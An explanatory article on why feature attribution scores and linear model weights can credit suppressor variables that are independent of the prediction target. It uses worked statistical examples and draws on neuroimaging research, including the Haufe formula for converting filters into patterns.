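# Why feature attribution methods credit inputs that are independent of the prediction target

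## What attribution scores are and what people read into them

In machine learning, a feature attribution method gives each input of a model, called a feature, a score for how much it mattered to the model's predictions. A feature can be a pixel in an image or a patient's age. People use the scores to check whether a model relies on sensible features, and often also to learn about the thing the model predicts. The scores can mislead people in the second use, because a feature that carries no information about the thing predicted can still get a high score. This can happen even with the best possible model and a method that works exactly as designed.

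Two features are enough to produce the effect. Suppose someone wants to predict a quantity y from two measurements. The first is y plus a disturbance d, and the second is the disturbance alone:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Here y and d are independent. On its own, x₁ is a noisy measurement of y, and x₂ carries no information about y. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the best model puts a weight of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂. Anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights will conclude that the two features matter equally.

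Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers. One channel records the brain signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. A large weight on the second channel is not evidence that it contains the brain signal. The two weights are equal in size only because both channels record the heartbeat at the same strength. If the second channel recorded it at a tenth of that strength, the best model would be x₁ − 10x₂, and the channel without the brain signal would have ten times the weight of the channel with it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, analyzed the general case and found that the weight on x₂ can be positive or negative, and smaller or larger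 than the weight on x₁.

### Model outputs and prediction targets

Supervised learning produces functions like the model x₁ − x₂. An algorithm starts with many past cases in which both the features and the quantity of interest were recorded, and it adjusts the numbers in a function until its output is close to the recorded quantity. The function is then used to predict that quantity for new cases, where it is not yet known. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of patients in critical care, where the features include age and existing conditions and the quantity of interest is whether the patient dies.

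The word "prediction" can blur the difference between the prediction target and the model output. The target, y, is the fact in the world, such as whether the patient died or survived. The output, often written ŷ, is the number the function returns. A good model's output is close to the target, but a feature's role in computing ŷ can still differ from its relation to y. In the two-feature example, x₂ has a weight of −1 in the computation but is independent of y. It is also independent of the output, which equals y, so knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict what the model will return. Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

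Attribution methods mostly explain a model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task this way: a method takes a model and one input and returns one number per feature, dividing the credit for the output among the features. This definition does not include the prediction target.

Scores can also be global or local. A global score applies to the whole model, so age gets one number for all patients, while a local score gives age a separate number for each patient. In a linear model, a feature's weight can serve as its global score. A common local score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for one version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

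Suppose y and d both average zero. When y = 1 and d = 3, x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3, so the local scores are +4 and −3, which add up to the output of 1. When y = 1 and d = 0, the scores are +1 and 0. The local score of x₂ therefore reflects how much noise the model removed in that case and carries no information about y.

Many readers still use such scores to draw conclusions about y. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP, which computes approximate Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. About 42.5% of the studies treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. Wang and colleagues then ran simulations with known true relationships.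 The scores often looked right on average but varied widely in quality, even when the model predicted well. Correlation among the features reduced their quality the most. The two-feature example also depends on correlation, since x₂ gets its weight only by sharing d with x₁.

Some medical writers are more careful. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review on a severe form of gallbladder inflammation, discusses a study in which SHAP identified low blood potassium or sodium as an important predictor. The abnormality was present in 87.7% of patients with the severe form and 48.1% of the others. The review still advises calling it a "model-associated predictor" and not a risk factor that AI discovered. The percentages show an association with the disease, which the SHAP score alone would not have shown.

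Another misreading is to treat the sign and size of a feature's score as a guide to which way to change the feature, as four participants did in a user study, *Explanation Navigator* (2026). This fails in the two-feature model. When x₂ is −3, its local score is −1 × −3, or +3. The score is positive, but raising x₂ lowers the output.

### Independent overall, dependent given a third variable

Two variables x and y are statistically independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, which means that p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. Otherwise, they are statistically associated. A feature that is independent of the target can still help to predict it, because two independent variables can become associated once a third is known, as a table of counts can show.

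Let y and d each be 0 or 1, and take 400 cases, 100 for each combination of values. As before, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

| Cases | x₂ = 0, y = 0 | x₂ = 0, y = 1 | x₂ = 1, y = 0 | x₂ = 1, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Those with x₁ = 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those with x₁ = 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Those with x₁ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Over all 400 cases, y is 1 half the time whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂ and y are independent. Among the 200 cases with x₁ = 1, however, y is always 1 when x₂ is 0 and always 0 when x₂ is 1. A guess from x₂ alone is right half the time. A guess from x₁ alone is right in 300 of the 400 cases, because it is right only half the time when x₁ = 1. Using both features raises accuracy to 100%.

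This happens because y and d both affect x₁, which makes x₁ what statisticians call a collider. Once a collider's value is known, its causes become dependent, and evidence for one is evidence against the other. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that models with several features use this kind of dependence to improve their predictions.

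### Informative, confounded and suppressor features

An informative feature is statistically associated with the target on its own. Blood glucose is informative about diabetes because people with diabetes tend to have higher readings.

A confounded feature is also associated with the target, but only because another variable influences both. For example, if someone who mostly photographs horses stamps a watermark on every picture, the watermark predicts horses in that collection, although it is not part of a horse. The photographer is the common cause. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. A model that relies on the watermark may do badly on other photographers' pictures.

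A suppressor variable is independent of the target and still improves prediction, because it is related to the noise in an informative feature. The feature x₂ is one. For an everyday case, Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test against the doctor's orders. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + random noise,

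where diabetes is 1 or 0. Leaving the noise aside, a reading of 125 fits a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100, and it equally fits a patient with diabetes who ate nothing. Knowing about the breakfast separates the two. In this model breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes, but a good diagnosis has to take it into account.

When Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for this example, a large breakfast counted as evidence against diabetes. This makes sense as a correction to the glucose reading, but a person who sees only the scores could think that a heavy breakfast protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe use "suppressor" more broadly, for any feature linked to the target through a collider, including features that are themselves informative.

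The same feature can play different roles in different datasets. A translucent watermark that is equally common on both classes of picture carries no information about the class. If it covers part of the animal, though, a good model may use it to infer what lies underneath. The watermark is then a suppressor, and relying on it tends to help. A high score on the watermark is not enough to tell which role it plays.

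### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues respond to this ambiguity with a formal requirement. In their 2026 paper, a method has the statistical association property if any statistically significant non-zero score for a single feature indicates a statistical association between that feature and the target. Writing eⱼ for the score of feature xⱼ, the requirement is:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

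The property constrains only the scores of features that have no association with the target. In the two-feature example, it requires a score of zero for x₂, up to statistical error, but doesn't specify a score for x₁. A method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it, and so would one that credited a confounded watermark, since the watermark is associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient. The idea comes from earlier work by Wilming and colleagues, who proposed association with the target as a precondition for calling a feature important. Part of its appeal was that researchers who build a synthetic dataset know which features are associated with the target, so they can check a method's scores against the truth.

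The argument for the property starts from what people want attribution scores for. Haufe and colleagues list three purposes and hold that anyone who uses the scores for them in effect assumes the property.

One use of attribution scores is to check a model and its data. The inventors of LIME gave the example of a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and uses them to decide whether to trust the prediction. This check can fail when a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and age may get a high score. A doctor who knows that the disease does not depend on age could then reject a sound model. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) lists "unfair model rejection" among the consequences of crediting suppressors, such as age in this example.

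A similar difficulty arises in audits for discrimination. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, but the disease it indicates is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for each sex, which gives sex a non-zero weight. An auditor may mistake that weight for bias, although the subtraction removes the influence of sex from the output.

Attribution is also used for scientific discovery. Researchers hope that a model will pick up patterns that ordinary statistics miss, such as an interaction among several genes, and that attribution will show which features are involved. When attribution highlights a brain region in a model of a neurological disease, people usually discuss the region as a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. If the region is a suppressor, follow-up experiments will look for a link that does not exist.

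People also use scores to choose what to change. An applicant might seek a higher salary based on a bank model's scores, and a doctor might change a medication based on a hospital model's scores. The effect on the model's output depends on whether the change is made in the data or in the world. Typing a lower x₂ into the two-feature model raises its output. Reducing the disturbance d in the world lowers x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output unchanged. Neither step changes y. This use also shows why the property is not sufficient. A symptom is strongly associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may do nothing for the disease.

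The property remains a proposal, and others dispute the standard behind it. Martin and Haufe accept that scientific discovery and model checking need it, but they object to judging features only one at a time. For example, if y is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, each coin alone is independent of y, but the pair determines it. Chen and colleagues had already argued that the right kind of score depends on the application. They want scores that reflect relationships in the data for biological discovery, but they think the aim in most other applications is to explain the model itself. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change to get the loan. If the bank decides using a model that computes x₁ − x₂, the applicant needs to know that x₂ affects the decision, even if x₂ is unrelated to repayment.

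## Why an accurate model uses an uninformative feature

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y perfectly because x₂ is an exact copy of the disturbance in x₁. Real measurements rarely include an exact copy, so Wilming and colleagues study a case where x₂ tracks the disturbance only roughly. The best model still puts a large weight on x₂, and a short calculation shows what determines the size of that weight.

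### The best weights for two noisy features

Let the target y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the features be

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

or, in vector form, x = (1, 0)y + noise. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ average zero, are independent of y and jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and their correlation is c. Since x₂ consists of noise alone, it has the same distribution whether y is +1 or −1. If c is not zero, however, x₂ carries information about n₁.

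The most accurate classifier picks the class under which the observed x is more probable. For Gaussian noise, the probability density of x in a class with average μ is proportional to exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). Here Σ is the noise covariance matrix, with rows (s₁², c·s₁·s₂) and (c·s₁·s₂, s₂²). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the terms quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

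log odds of y = +1: 2 · (1, 0) Σ⁻¹ x

This is a weighted sum of the two features, so no non-linear model can do better on this problem. Inverting Σ gives the weights:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(1, 0)ᵀ = (s₂², −c·s₁·s₂) / (s₁²s₂²(1 − c²)) ∝ (1, −c·s₁/s₂)

The quantity c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of the line that best predicts n₁ from x₂. In effect, the model uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtracts the estimate.

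In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues set s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. Then c·s₁·s₂ is about 0.506 and the denominator is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.144, so the weights are (0.5, −0.506)/0.144, or about (3.47, −3.51). Scaling the first weight to 1 gives (1, −1.01).

Each score's accuracy depends on how much noise remains in it. If a score equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its sign matches y with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Subtracting the estimated noise reduces the noise variance from s₁² to s₁²(1 − c²).

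| Features used | Score | Noise variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ alone | x₂ | no signal present | 50% |
| x₁ alone | x₁ | 0.8 | Φ(1.118) = 86.8% |
| Both | x₁ − 1.01x₂ | 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 | Φ(1.863) = 96.9% |

Adding x₂, which is useless on its own, removes about three-quarters of the errors. For example, when x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, the probability that y is +1 is 38% based on x₁ alone. But x₂ lets the model estimate the noise in x₁ at about −1.01, and subtracting that noise gives a corrected value of +0.81. With both features, the probability is 99.6%.

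### How large the weight can get

The weight on x₂ is |c|·s₁/s₂ times as large as the weight on x₁. This ratio has no upper limit because s₂ can be arbitrarily close to zero. With s₂ = 0.01 and the other values as before, x₂ gets about 72 times the weight of x₁, and the accuracy stays at 96.9% because the remaining noise does not depend on s₂. Haufe and colleagues (2026) warn that linear models can give "arbitrarily high weights" to features with no association with the target.

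The sign of a weight can also mislead. In their 2013 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues constructed a Gaussian example with negatively correlated noise, where the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The correlation with the class label was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the second channel was strong positive evidence for the class.

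Part of the problem is that a feature's weight depends on its units. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, and a disease depends only on how far a person's pressure is above normal. A reading of 140 is 20 above normal for a 40-year-old but exactly normal for an 80-year-old. A good model therefore computes pressure − 0.5 × age, so the weight on age is −0.5, half the size of the weight on pressure. If the hospital records age in decades, the same model has a weight of −5 on age, five times the size of the weight on pressure.

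Putting all features on a common scale removes this arbitrariness, but the uninformative feature still has a nonzero weight. In the Gaussian example, dividing each feature by its standard deviation changes the weights from (1, −1.01) to about (1, −0.53). With more features, a suppressor can have the largest weight even on a common scale. Suppose ten sensors each record the signal, a shared disturbance and their own noise, and an eleventh records only the disturbance. The best model adds up the ten readings and subtracts ten times the eleventh. If the signal, the disturbance and each sensor's own noise all have the same variance, the eleventh sensor still has almost six times the weight of any other after rescaling.

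Photographs provide a similar case, since Haufe and colleagues list lighting among the likely suppressors in image classification. Imagine a classifier that has to tell light fabric from dark fabric in front of a white wall. The brightness of the fabric in the picture is the share of light it reflects multiplied by the light that falls on it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log brightness of fabric = log reflectance + log illumination

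log brightness of wall = log illumination + a constant

This example has the same form as x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. The wall contains no information about the fabric, but a good classifier compares the two by giving the wall's pixels a negative weight. The example matches these equations only if the photographer used the same range of lighting for both fabrics. If most of the light fabric had been photographed at noon, the wall alone would predict the class and no longer be a pure suppressor.

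Suppressors also appear in ordinary survey data. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) describes a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, education level had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to the regression raised the explained share of salary variation from 22% to 36%. Its weight was negative, so a reader of the weights alone could conclude that education lowers an administrator's pay. At public institutions, adding education level raised the explained share only from 26% to 28%.

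### Why x₂ becomes relevant once x₁ is known

The causal structure of the Gaussian example explains why x₂ helps. Call the source of the shared noise d. The arrows below run from causes to effects:

y → x₁ ← d → x₂

Two arrows meet at x₁, so it is a collider, like the sum in the earlier table of counts. Its causes become dependent once its value is known. For example, x₁ = 0 fits y = +1 with noise of −1 and y = −1 with noise of +1 equally well. Knowing x₂ as well changes the probability that y = +1 to about 97% if x₂ is −0.5, or about 3% if x₂ is +0.5.

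This can happen even if the target does not cause x₁. In the blood-pressure case, an abnormal elevation raises both the reading and the risk of disease, while age raises only the reading. The reading is therefore a collider of age and the elevation. Given the reading, age is informative about the elevation, and so about the disease.

Researchers who study causes call this kind of association collider bias and usually try to avoid it. Martin and Haufe regard collider bias and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon. The association improves a model's predictions but misleads anyone who reads the model as an account of causes.

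Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, found that the causal structures behind classical suppressors make them equivalent to instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is related to a treatment and is connected with the outcome only through that treatment. Textbooks on educational and psychological measurement have long recommended including suppressors in a regression, while recent work on causal inference recommends leaving instrumental variables out. Kim attributes the conflict to a difference in purpose, which is prediction for the textbooks and causal explanation for the recent work.

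### What "suppressor" has meant

Pandey and Elliott trace the idea to Mendershausen, who in 1939 described "clearing variates" that had no connection with the outcome but were connected with one of its predictors. In 1941 the psychologist Paul Horst divided predictors into prediction variables and suppression variables. He expected suppression variables to get negative weights and to "suppress the irrelevant components of the prediction variables". In his later example about pilots, verbal ability had almost no correlation with navigational skill, but it did correlate with scores for technical ability. Adding verbal ability to those scores improved the prediction of who would navigate well. The usual explanation is that a written test of technical ability partly measures how well people read.

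Later writers changed the meaning of "suppressor". Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, attribute three conditions to Horst: a suppressor is uncorrelated with the outcome, correlates with the other predictor and increases the variance explained. They contrast this with Darlington's 1968 definition, in which a suppressor has a negative weight even though no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome. If we assume the second brain channel in the (1, 2) example is exactly uncorrelated with the class, it meets Horst's conditions but not Darlington's, because its weight is positive. Reversing the sign of its readings would make it meet both definitions.

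In 1974, Conger proposed identifying a suppressor by its effect on the weights of other features, not by its own weight. In the Gaussian example, a linear regression of y on x₁ alone gives x₁ a weight of 0.56. Adding x₂ to the regression raises that weight to 0.78, so x₂ is a suppressor for x₁ in Conger's sense. A feature that is correlated with the outcome can also meet this definition.

Friedman and Wall divided two-predictor regressions into regions, which *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) describes in full. In one type, "enhancement", the two features together explain more of the outcome's variance than the sum of what each explains alone. In the Gaussian example, x₁ alone explains 55.6% of the variance, x₂ alone explains none, and the pair explains 77.6%. Horst's original kind of suppressor always falls under enhancement, while the region labelled "suppression" contains other cases.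 Martin and Haufe observe that published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other and that some make sense only for linear models. Any estimate of how common suppressors are therefore depends on the definition used.

### The difference from overfitting

A model can also put weight on an uninformative feature by chance. In any finite dataset, pure noise will correlate with the target to some extent, and a model that fits this correlation overfits the data. Such a weight tends to shrink toward zero as the data grow, but the weight on a suppressor remains because it doesn't come from chance.

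More data makes the weight on the suppressor x₂ more certain. In a regression of y on x₁ and x₂, that weight approaches −0.79 as the number of cases, n, grows. It typically lies within about 0.08 of that value with 100 cases and within about 0.008 with 10,000. If x₂ is replaced with a feature x₃ that has the same variance of 0.5 but is independent of everything else, the weight on x₃ shrinks toward zero instead. It typically differs from zero by about 0.94/√n, which is 0.09 with 100 cases and 0.009 with 10,000.

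On new cases, a model without x₃ predicts at least as well, on average, as one with it, whereas leaving out x₂ lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%. In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues call weights like the one on x₂ "necessary and systematic". They add in their 2026 paper that the best linear model in such examples is unique, so no linear model that ignores the suppressor is equally accurate. Collecting more data and testing on fresh cases, the standard remedies for overfitting, therefore tend to keep suppressors in a model.

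In a small dataset, it can be hard to tell whether a fit that relies on uninformative features is real or accidental. Nazifi and Fadishei simulated two features with correlations of −0.056 and −0.0004 with the outcome, which together explained 99.9% of its variance. The features were almost perfectly correlated with each other, so the prediction depended on the tiny difference between them. In *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, the statistician Christensen warns that small errors in the features can produce such a fit by accident. He knows of no way to find out whether the fit is real except to collect more data.

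### Suppressors with a slight association

Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. A slight association changes the weights gradually, as a formula in Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, makes clear. For variables scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the regression weight on x₂ is

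(r_y2 − r_y1 × r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the two features with the outcome and r_12 is their correlation with each other. The weight depends on whether r_y2 is larger or smaller than the product r_y1 × r_12. Nickerson and Brown fix r_y1 at 0.44 and r_12 at 0.60 and vary r_y2. The row with a weight of zero is an addition, calculated from their formula.

| Correlation of x₂ with the outcome | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
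|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0.264 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

When the correlation between x₂ and the outcome is 0.10, the weight on x₂ is negative even though the correlation is positive, because x₂'s usefulness as a correction for x₁ outweighs the little direct information it provides about the outcome. Statisticians call this negative suppression. The two effects cancel at a correlation of 0.264, where the weight is zero, and the weight is positive only above that value.

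In the Gaussian example, adding a little signal to x₂ can lower the model's accuracy. Let x₂ = εy + n₂, where ε is the amount of signal in x₂. The best weights are now proportional to Σ⁻¹(1, ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.1, x₂ alone is right 55.6% of the time, and the weights are about (1, −0.95). The pair is right 95.4% of the time, less often than when x₂ contained no signal, because subtracting x₂ now removes some of the signal along with the noise.

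The statistical association property requires a score of zero for x₂ at ε = 0. At ε = 0.1, x₂ is associated with the target, so the property permits any score, even though the model uses x₂ in almost the same way. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what numerical importance such a feature should have.

As ε grows further, the best model's weight on x₂ shrinks, reaching zero at ε = c·s₂/s₁, or about 0.63. At that point x₂ alone predicts the target correctly 81.4% of the time, but adding it does not improve predictions made from x₁.

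## Filters and patterns in linear models

Weights can thus miss an informative feature as well as credit a suppressor, because they describe how to calculate the target from the features. Most readers instead want to know how strongly the target shows up in each feature. For linear models, a formula converts the weights into measures of that strength.

### Forward and backward models

In their 2013 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how the data arise. It treats the features as a mixture of hidden sources plus noise:

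x = As + noise

Here x is the list of features, s is the list of sources, and A is a matrix with one column per source. Each column is a pattern, which gives the strength and sign of that source's contribution to each feature.

A backward model goes in the opposite direction and estimates the sources from the features:

ŝ = Wᵀx

Each column of W is a filter, the set of weights that extracts one source. A classifier or regression with a single output has one filter, w, which is its list of weights.

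The example x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d has the forward model

x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)d

The target y is the signal, and its pattern is (1, 0) because it appears only in x₁. The disturbance d is a distractor, a structured part of the input that does not vary with the target. It appears equally in both features. The filter that extracts y is (1, −1). Its dot product with the signal's pattern is 1 and with the distractor's pattern is 0, so it passes the signal at full strength and cancels the distractor.

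A filter can also give zero weight to an input that contains the signal it extracts. The filter that extracts d is (0, 1), because x₂ alone gives d exactly. It gives x₁ no weight, even though d contributes equally to both inputs.

With noisier data, the best filter is a compromise between amplifying the signal and cancelling the noise. In the Gaussian example whose best weights are proportional to (1, 2), the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the signal lies entirely along (1, 0). The noise covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and about 95% of the noise variance lies along the direction (1, −0.31). The table compares three sets of weights. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared signal divided by the noise variance, both measured in the output.

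| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Direction | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Along the signal | 2.2 | 93.1% |
| (0.31, 1) | Perpendicular to the main noise | 3.5 | 97.0% |
| (1, 2) | Best compromise | 5.4 | 99.0% |

If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the best filter would point along the signal, but here the filter points 63 degrees away from it. It is impossible to tell from the weight of 2 on the second feature alone how much of it amplifies signal and how much cancels noise.

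### Why brain imaging met the problem early

Psychologists had described suppressors in the 1940s, but brain researchers had particular reasons to encounter them. For many years, brain researchers mostly related one measurement channel at a time to a stimulus or a behaviour. Later they adopted models that combine many channels, because such models can cancel noise. Brain recordings contain a lot of noise that is shared across channels. In electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, the tissue of the head spreads the signal from each source over many electrodes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), neighbouring voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, have highly correlated noise.

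Brain researchers also use the same models for different purposes. A paralyzed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface needs an accurate output, regardless of which channels produce it. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

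The same problem arises with time. Suppose a classifier detects the brain's response to a stimulus from two features, the activity before the stimulus and the activity after it. The difference between the two is a good measure of the response, so the earlier activity may get a large negative weight. Someone who assumed that a large weight means a feature is informative could conclude that the brain responded to the stimulus before it appeared.

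### The formula for turning filters into patterns

Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model. It has the form x = Aŝ + ε, where the leftover part ε is uncorrelated with the extracted sources ŝ. Its patterns are

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The formula assumes that all variables average zero and that no output is a linear combination of the others.

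The proof calculates the covariance between features and outputs in two ways. Since ŝ = Wᵀx, this covariance is ΣₓW. Under the forward model, it is also AΣŝ, because ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for A gives the formula.

For a model with one output, the formula reduces to one number per feature:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The filter combines the features to get the output. The pattern describes how each feature varies with the output, and its entry for a feature is the slope of the line that best predicts that feature from the output.

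In the Gaussian example, the output is ŝ = x₁ + 2x₂. The difference between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, so Σₓ has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying by the weights gives

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly locates the signal in the first feature, although the second has twice the weight.

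The covariance between the output and x₂ is zero because two contributions cancel. The weight of 2 on x₂ contributes +0.30. The noise in x₁ tends to fall when x₂ rises, which contributes −0.30. If the sum were not zero, x₂ would still contain information about the noise left in the output, and a different weight could remove more of that noise.

Patterns also avoid the problem of units. In the blood-pressure example, the model outputs how far a person's blood pressure is above normal for their age. If that amount is unrelated to age, the pattern entry for age is zero whether the hospital records age in years or decades.

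The calculation is easy. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on magnetic recordings of the brain, multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data and plots the result on a map of the scalp. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* applies the formula to connections between 419 brain regions, and uses head motion instead of the heartbeat to show why the weights alone can mislead. Researchers have also used the formula outside neuroscience. For example, *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) regresses each feature of a bone's internal structure on the model's score.

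### Results on simulated and recorded brain activity

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners with opposite signs, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise, and the noise had randomly chosen correlations between channels. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell two conditions apart. They used one version with no penalty on the weights, one with a penalty on their absolute size (L1), which sets many weights to zero, and one with a penalty on their squares (L2), which shrinks them all.

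The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the signal's true pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter without penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter with L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter with L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the condition | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the condition | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns from the three models | 0.96 to 0.99 |

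The paper's text attributes the value 0.44 to ordinary least squares. But its list of methods has no least-squares classifier, and the results chart labels this filter as logistic regression without a penalty.

All three filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights were stable across the simulated datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. The patterns from the three models were nearly the same, although the filters looked very different.

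The table also shows how correlation and covariance differ. The signal was equally strong in the upper left and lower left corners, but the distractor added a lot of variance in the upper left, which lowered the correlation there without changing the covariance. A pattern is based on covariance, so it measures how strongly a source appears in a channel, not how clearly it stands out from the rest of the channel.

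The true pattern in a real recording is unknown, but for EEG, physics provides a way to check estimates. A small patch of active brain tissue acts roughly like a tiny battery, producing a smooth field on the scalp that researchers can calculate. Haufe and colleagues analyzed five minutes of EEG recorded with 59 electrodes from a person sitting in a car with eyes closed. They extracted the five components with the strongest alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second that is prominent at rest. For each component, they searched for the single source whose field best matched the filter and the one whose field best matched the pattern.

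The best-fitting fields correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted to the patterns lay in areas of the motor and visual systems that earlier research had linked to these rhythms. Those fitted to the filters all ended up at the surface of the brain, and would have landed in the skull or skin if the search had extended that far. The patterns therefore look like fields a brain could produce, while the filters mostly do not, although a good fit does not prove that a source is in the right place.

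A third dataset combined fMRI with electrical recordings from inside the visual cortex of an anaesthetized macaque. In the pattern, the blood response peaked about 5 seconds after the electrical activity and dipped below its normal level at about 15 seconds, as other studies had found. The filter also had its highest weights at about 5 seconds but was much noisier.

### Why penalties on the weights are not a cure

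In the simulation, the penalized filters resembled the true pattern more closely than the unpenalized one did, but this does not show that a stronger penalty would make weights safe to read. Many researchers hope that a sparse model, one with few non-zero weights, will keep only the features that matter. Haufe and colleagues object that a sparsity penalty assumes the filter is sparse, whereas researchers may only have good reason to believe that the pattern is, for example because they think a mental process involves few brain regions. A sparse filter can extract a source that appears in many channels, while a source that appears in a single channel may need a filter with many weights, since several other channels may help to cancel its noise.

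An L2 penalty changes the relative weights in the other two-feature Gaussian example, where the best weights are (1, −1.01). If a regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, its weights are proportional to (0.5 + λ, −0.506) for the same noise variances and correlation as before. The table gives the weight and the pattern entry of the suppressor x₂, each relative to that of x₁.

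| Penalty λ | Weight on x₂ | Pattern entry of x₂ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.01 | 0 | 96.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | 0.06 | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.16 | 93.9% |
| Very large | Close to 0 | 0.28 | 86.8% |

The weight on the suppressor shrinks but never reaches zero, and accuracy falls with it. A strong enough L1 penalty would remove x₂, which also lowers accuracy to 86.8%. People who choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data will therefore tend to keep a useful suppressor.

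The pattern gets worse as the weights seem to improve, because a penalized model cancels less of the noise, and the noise left in its output is correlated with x₂. In the last row, the model gives almost no weight to x₂, which is independent of the target, but the pattern entry for x₂ is more than a quarter as large as the entry for x₁. A pattern therefore meets the statistical association property only if the model's output shares no noise with the uninformative features.

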